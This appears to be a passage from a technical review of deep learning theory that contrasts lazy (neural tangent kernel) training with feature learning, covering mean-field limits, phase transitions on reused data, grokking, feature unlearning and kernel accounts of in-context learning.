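In 2022, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz gave a related condition for labels that depend on a few coordinates of an input made of +1s and −1s. Any such label is a sum of products of coordinates. It has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each contains at most one coordinate that has not appeared before. The function x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has this property because each product adds one new coordinate, while x_1x_2x_3 on its own lacks it because it introduces three at once. Abbe and his coauthors describe the property as necessary and nearly sufficient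 for SGD to learn such functions. Berthier and colleagues summarize the positive result as showing that a two-stage training scheme needs on the order of d samples when the property holds.

### Time, depth and fresh data

The error bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with training time, so they are informative only for times shorter than about log m. Mei and colleagues note that one can construct problems whose convergence time is constant in d and others where it is exponential in d. The theory therefore does not guarantee that feature learning is fast, and researchers must work out the convergence time for each class of targets, as Berthier and colleagues did for single-index models.

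The mean-field description is harder to extend to deeper networks, because each neuron's input depends on all the neurons of the layer below, whereas in a two-layer network the neurons contribute separately to the output. In *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Nguyen (2019) proposed equations for any number of layers, but described his derivation as non-rigorous. He trained four-layer networks with 100 to 1,600 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and the learning curves of the wider networks nearly coincided. This suggests that a limit exists beyond two layers, but does not explain what the extra layers contribute.

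The most serious restriction is the one-pass assumption, which leaves out overfitting. One can formally apply the mean-field equation to a fixed training set by treating that set as the data distribution, but the equation then describes only the training error, and the problem no longer has the symmetry that made the examples solvable.

### Feature learning on reused data

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, drop this assumption. Their work, which the collaboration supported, analyses gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step, with n and d growing at a fixed ratio. Only the first layer trains, and the width is either one or a large number that does not grow with d. They replace the mean-field equation with dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics that tracks how the weights come to depend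 on data that is used repeatedly.

The label depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input, and these can be easy or hard. Roughly, a direction is easy if some function of the label correlates with the input along it. It is hard if the expected input along it is zero given the label and the input along the other relevant directions. If y = ⟨u, x⟩², the label is the same for either sign of ⟨u, x⟩, so u is hard. If y is a generic symmetric function of two coordinates, their sum is easy and their difference is hard.

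Earlier work by Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that a suitable network learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang prove that it learns none of the hard directions within any fixed number of steps. The network starts to overfit during this time.

The hard directions become visible in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a single neuron it has the form

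H = (1/n) Σ_i g_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where g_i depends on the label and the current prediction. When y = ⟨u, x⟩², the examples with large labels are those whose inputs extend far along u in either direction. The network predicts too little for them, which tends to make g_i negative, so the training error curves downwards along u. With few samples, random fluctuations in the other directions produce equally negative curvature and hide u. Above a threshold value of n/d, one negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a definite overlap with u. Gradient descent that has stalled near a saddle can then escape in a useful direction.

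This is hard to prove because the weights in H depend on the same data as the x_i. Montanari and Wang show that, given the path of the weights so far, the data matrix behaves like fresh Gaussian noise plus a low-rank correction. The correction can create isolated eigenvalues but leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged.

They computed a threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0 for noiseless phase retrieval, where the target is ⟨u, x⟩², using one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The best known efficient method, a spectral algorithm by Marco Mondelli and Montanari, works above 0.5, and no method can work below 0.5. For d = 4,000, the network needs about 24,000 samples and the spectral algorithm about 2,000. The spectral algorithm also takes an eigenvector of a weighted sum of the x_i x_iᵀ, but its weights are chosen to make u stand out. In the network, the loss and the activation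 determine the weights, which are poorly suited to this purpose. The threshold is about 4.35 at the random start and rises to 5.85 after ten steps of training. The figure of 6.0 comes from extrapolating this curve to long times.

Simulations agree with the predicted thresholds. Montanari and Wang ran gradient descent 60 times at each setting, with d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 and a range of n/d. Each run lasted at most 1,000 steps and counted as a success if the overlap between the learned direction and u reached one half. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around n/d = 6. For another activation, with a predicted threshold of 3.6, the rate rose near n/d = 3.6.

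This picture also accounts for grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later, often abruptly, begins to predict new data well. With d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training error fell while the test error stayed near its initial value. Then the neuron aligned with u, and the generalization error dropped to zero. The delay was shorter with more data. In runs with a smaller step size, the error did not drop at n/d = 5, dropped after about 300 steps at 10 and about 100 steps at 15, and stayed small at 50, where learning was fast. Near the threshold, the informative eigenvalue is barely separate from the others, so the escape is slow. Overfitting comes first here because the only relevant direction is hard to learn. On easier targets, Montanari and Urbani found that overfitting came after feature learning.

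Montanari and Wang prove how the Hessian's spectrum changes after a fixed number of steps, as n and d go to infinity. They also prove its long-time limit, assuming that the DMFT process settles down. The theorem doesn't cover the escape itself, which takes a number of steps that grows like log d. A heuristic argument, supported by the simulations, suggests that gradient descent then follows the negative direction and learns u, but nobody has yet proved this.

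## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

### What fixed features cost

A quadratic target is about the most favourable nonlinear case for the neural tangent model, which cannot fit cubics when the width is only proportional to the dimension. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated the test error that random features, the neural tangent model and full training each reach on such a target with unlimited data. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the activation is quadratic, and the label is

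y = b + ⟨x, Bx⟩,

where B is a symmetric d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the label depends on that direction.

Let ρ = m/d and c = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²), where Tr(B) is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖B‖² is the sum of their squares. For large m and d and isotropic random weights, the test errors, as fractions of the error from always predicting the mean, are

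- random features: 1 − cρ/(1 + ρ);
- neural tangent model: (1 − ρ)² + cρ(1 − ρ) for ρ < 1, and 0 for larger ρ;
- full training: 1 − (sum of the m largest squared eigenvalues)/‖B‖².

Suppose a quarter of the eigenvalues are 1, the rest are 0, and the network has m = d/4 neurons. Then Tr(B) and ‖B‖² both equal d/4, so c = (d/4)²/(d × d/4) = 1/4. Random features reach 1 − 0.25 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.95, barely better than a constant. The neural tangent model reaches 0.75² + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61. Full training reaches 0, because d/4 neurons are just enough to cover the d/4 directions that matter, and SGD finds those directions. For the same target, other widths give:

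| m/d | Random features | Neural tangent model | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

The neural tangent model fits the target only along the random subspace that its initial weights span. In coordinates where the first m axes span that subspace, the model can match every entry of B except those whose row and column both belong to the other d − m axes. When m = d/4, these unmatched entries make up (3/4)² = 9/16 of B, which accounts for most of the 0.61. Once m reaches d, the random weights span the whole space and the gap between the neural tangent model and full training closes. Ghorbani and colleagues expect a gap to remain at larger widths for targets of higher degree.

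Random features do worse because isotropic weights are spread evenly over all directions, so at these widths the model recovers little more than the average eigenvalue of B. If the random weights were drawn only from the d/4 relevant directions, the general formula would give an error of 0.50 at m = d/4 instead of 0.95. The improvement would be due entirely to the directions of the weights, since the width and the number of trained weights are the same.

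The result for full training is a theorem about one-pass SGD with the second-layer weights fixed at one. Every stationary point other than a global minimum has a direction in which the error curves downwards, so SGD does not get stuck. The theorem holds in the limit where the step size goes to zero and then the training time goes to infinity, so it gives no bound on the number of samples. In simulations with d = 450 and between 45 and 4,500 neurons, the errors agreed closely with all three formulas.

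These formulas assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which is not true of images. Several studies had replaced trained networks with kernels on image tasks and lost little accuracy, which seems to contradict the theory. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed an explanation that they call the spiked covariates model. The label depends only on d_0 signal directions, and the input has variance r² ≥ 1 along each of them and variance 1 along every other direction. They proved that a kernel method then needs roughly d_eff^ℓ samples to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target, where

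d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²)

is the effective dimension. For d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, the sizes they used in simulations, this gives:

| Variance r² of signal directions | Effective dimension | Samples for the quadratic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | about 260 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would on the 16 signal coordinates alone, so feature learning can add little. The width a fully trained network needs to represent the target depends on d_0 and not on r, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the representation. In simulations, the test error of trained networks also rose as r fell, though more slowly than the kernel's.

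The natural analogue in images is frequency. Most of the variation between images is in the coarse, low-frequency patterns, and Ghorbani and colleagues hypothesized that the labels depend mainly on the same patterns. If so, noise in the high frequencies should hurt kernels more than networks. They tested this by adding noise to greyscale airplane and cat pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in both the training set of 10,000 images and the test set of 2,000. Without noise, the accuracies of a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons and the neural tangent kernel differed by 0.6 percentage points. When the noise was three times as large as the image, they differed by 4.5 points.

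The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training pictures of clothing. The opposite test replaced the low frequencies with noise and left the high ones intact. Kernels again lost accuracy faster than networks, including on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer convolutional network. The experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they also show that learned features added very little on unmodified images at these sample sizes.

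Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that learned features can outperform fixed ones even when the learner must succeed on every input distribution. Earlier proofs of this advantage all assumed a particular distribution, and Feldman and coauthors had asked in 2026 whether it could hold across all distributions.

His inputs consist of k blocks of k² bits. The label is positive if at least one block satisfies a hidden rule, which requires some of its bits to be 1 and some others to be 0. A two-layer ReLU network takes one noisy gradient step on its first layer, using only the signs of the gradient, and then trains its second layer with SGD. After the first step, some neurons count how many bits in a block conflict with a few positive examples, and the second layer combines these counts into approximate versions of the hidden rules.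 For a fixed target accuracy, the computation needed for training is at most exponential in k^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A linear rule on fixed features needs exponentially many features in k to represent all the possible labellings.

Each neuron in this network connects to a single block, so the design reflects part of the task's structure. That does not explain the network's advantage, because the lower bound covers every fixed feature map, including those built around the same blocks. However, the bound on the resources needed to train the network also grows faster than any power of the number of input bits. The lower bound applies to linear rules that reproduce every label exactly, while the network only has to reach a small error. The proof establishes the advantage in principle but does not directly show how large it is in practice.

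### Laziness as a stage of training

Montanari and Urbani studied gradient flow on a fixed, noisy data set whose labels follow a single-index model with direction u. All the second-layer weights start at the same value a, and the width m grows while α = n/(md), the number of samples per first-layer weight, stays fixed. If a starts at order one, training has three stages:

| Time | Overlap of the w_i with u | Second-layer weights | Errors |
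|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | grows | order 1 | training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | remains large | grow slowly | training error falls slowly, test error changes little |
| Order m and later | falls to order 1/√m | grow to order √m | training error goes to zero, test error rises |

Mean-field theory describes the first stage of training. By the end of the last stage, the test error is that of a kernel method that does not adapt to the data, and the network has lost the feature it learned, an effect called feature unlearning.

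When the network starts to fit noise depends on how fast its second-layer weights a_i grow, because small second-layer weights cannot fit noise. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett limits how closely the network's outputs can match random labels to a constant times the average |a_i| times √(d/n). Since n = αmd, this bound is proportional to the average |a_i| divided by √(αm), so fitting noise of standard deviation τ requires an average |a_i| of at least about τ√(αm). With α = 0.3, τ = 0.3, m = 10,000 and an assumed constant of one, the threshold is about 16. A network with a = 1 is far below this threshold and cannot interpolate, even though it has more than three times as many weights as training examples.

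Once the network has learned u, most of the remaining training error is noise, and gradient flow reduces it by increasing a. The correction to the mean-field solution grows like t/m, so the mean-field description should fail at times of order m. The growth of a also causes the network to lose the feature. The degree-k part of the network's output is proportional to a times the k-th power of the overlap with u. With a = 100 and an overlap of 0.01, the linear part is still of order 1, but the quadratic part is of order 0.01, so the network continues to fit the linear part of the target and loses the rest.

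When a starts at order √m, the network largely skips the useful stage. Its test error quickly falls to about the level of the best linear approximation, as NTK theory predicts. The w_i then move far, but perpendicular to u, so they fit noise and the test error does not improve. Large first-layer movements are therefore not enough for feature learning.

Early stopping helps because the test error is lowest around the end of the first stage, before a is large enough to fit the noise. Montanari and Urbani conclude that training until interpolation is generally suboptimal, whereas in the linear theory interpolation is sometimes harmless. They also find that the time to overfitting grows with the width m. This holds at fixed n/(md), where a network with twice the width also has twice the data, so it does not imply that widening a network on the same data set delays overfitting.

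Most of this account is unproven. The calculation uses DMFT and replaces each example's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The large-width stages come from perturbation theory and numerical solutions, which were not precise enough to determine exactly how the onset and length of the last stage scale with m. Simulations are the main evidence that the Gaussian approximation is harmless. In SGD runs on two-layer networks with d = 200 and α = 0.3, the second-layer weights and both errors followed the predicted curves well.

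Two results hold without the Gaussian approximation. One shows that the second-layer weights grow at most linearly in time, which keeps the generalization error small at times well below m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, while overfitting is predicted to begin at a time on the order of 10,000. The other shows that training follows the mean-field equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). Both results support the account of early training, but neither proves that the network later overfits or loses its features.

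Feature unlearning can also happen without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analysed SGD that uses a fresh batch at every step, so the network has no fixed set of noisy labels to memorize. In the wide limit, two equations describe training, one for the overlap with u and one for a. The overlap changes quickly at first, then both the overlap and a drift slowly along a curve. This drift either increases the overlap or returns it to zero, depending on the nonlinear parts of the target and the activation. A larger initial a, still of order one, makes unlearning less likely. Stopping early may therefore matter even when data are plentiful.

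The step size also affects whether a wide network is lazy. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) let m, n and d grow together and took two gradient steps on the first layer, with sizes proportional to m^p and m^q, where both exponents are below one half. The second step adds q/(1/2 − p) directions, rounded down, to the first-layer weights. It adds none if both exponents are 0.2 and four if both are 0.4. If the target has no linear part, the second step can still learn relevant directions when it reuses the first step's batch, but not when it uses a fresh one.

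Mei and colleagues noted in 2019 that lazy behaviour can come before feature learning as well as after it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts of grokking as a delayed move from lazy training to feature learning, the reverse of the order in Montanari and Urbani's mean-field runs. Whether a network is lazy therefore depends on the initial size of the a_i, the step size, the target and the length of training as well as its width, and one run can include both regimes.

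### Which regime practical networks are in

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly networks and their kernels improve with more data. They argued that a comparison at a single sample size can mislead, because the ranking may change with n. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic but realistic images. They trained a convolutional network, the linear model given by its gradients at the random start, and the infinite-width NTK, and fitted the classification error on new images by a power law n^(−β):

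| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Finite-width NTK at the random start | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage with different learning rates, optimizers and stopping rules. Its exponent was still about 0.28 with 16 or 1,024 channels instead of 64. The kernel computed from the current weights kept improving through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few epochs.

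Vyas and colleagues chose a parametrization in which the network must become lazy at infinite width. With 4,000 training images, its accuracy first rose with width and then declined towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The decline was stronger in a second task with 1,000 images of house numbers, where they could test widths up to 4,096. In these experiments, the lazy limit therefore set in only at widths well above the most accurate ones. They do not claim that this happens for every data set and architecture. The result is compatible with the tiny gap on clean airplane and cat images, because two methods can have similar errors at 10,000 examples and still improve at different rates as the data grows.

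*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions whether lazy training excludes useful changes inside the network. It argues that the hidden-layer outputs can still evolve in the lazy regime, and tests this with a two-layer ReLU network trained on text8, a standard text data set. The disagreement is partly about what counts as feature learning. Changes in the hidden layer are weaker evidence of it than movement towards the directions on which the label depends, as the lazy runs of Montanari and Urbani illustrate.

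The best recent evidence for the kernel side comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies a simple version in which every task is a linear function. Each training prompt contains L input-output pairs from one task in a fixed pool, and the model must predict the output for a further input. The best strategy on the training prompts is to memorize the pool and identify which task each prompt uses. To handle new tasks, the model must instead do something close to ridge regression on the examples in the prompt.

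Turnbull and Simon show that kernels with fixed features do learn to handle new tasks. As the number of prompts grows, a kernel first learns the average task in the pool. After roughly L²d²/2 prompts, which is about 8,000 for d = 8 and L = 16, it learns a cubic function of the prompt that approximates ridge regression. Higher-degree polynomials then pull its predictions towards the memorized tasks, so good performance on new tasks is an intermediate stage before memorization. A random-features network trained on four carefully chosen tasks in three dimensions handled new tasks almost perfectly and had still not memorized the four after a billion prompts.

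The theory also predicts which properties of the pool allow memorization. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, so a model can memorize only through the higher-order statistics in which a finite pool differs from a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on pools of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different fourth-order statistics. All the transformers first learned to handle new tasks. Reducing the pool's fourth-order deviation from a Gaussian to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization. When this deviation was zero, the transformer continued to handle new tasks throughout training.

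The prediction held for a model that is free to learn features, and the change to the pool makes this result more convincing than a fit to a learning curve. It does not show that the transformers were lazy, because Berthier and colleagues derived the same progression from low to high degree for networks whose neurons move. The order of learning therefore cannot distinguish the two views. The amount of data required is a better test, and Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient and that memorization is particularly hard to reach without it. Their analysis covers linear tasks with Gaussian inputs and leaves natural language to future work.

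Some of the general theory of transformers still depends on lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the error that match under this condition. A full account of feature learning would also need an equation for how the kernel changes during training, a description of the functions the final kernel can represent, and bounds on test error for a changing kernel.
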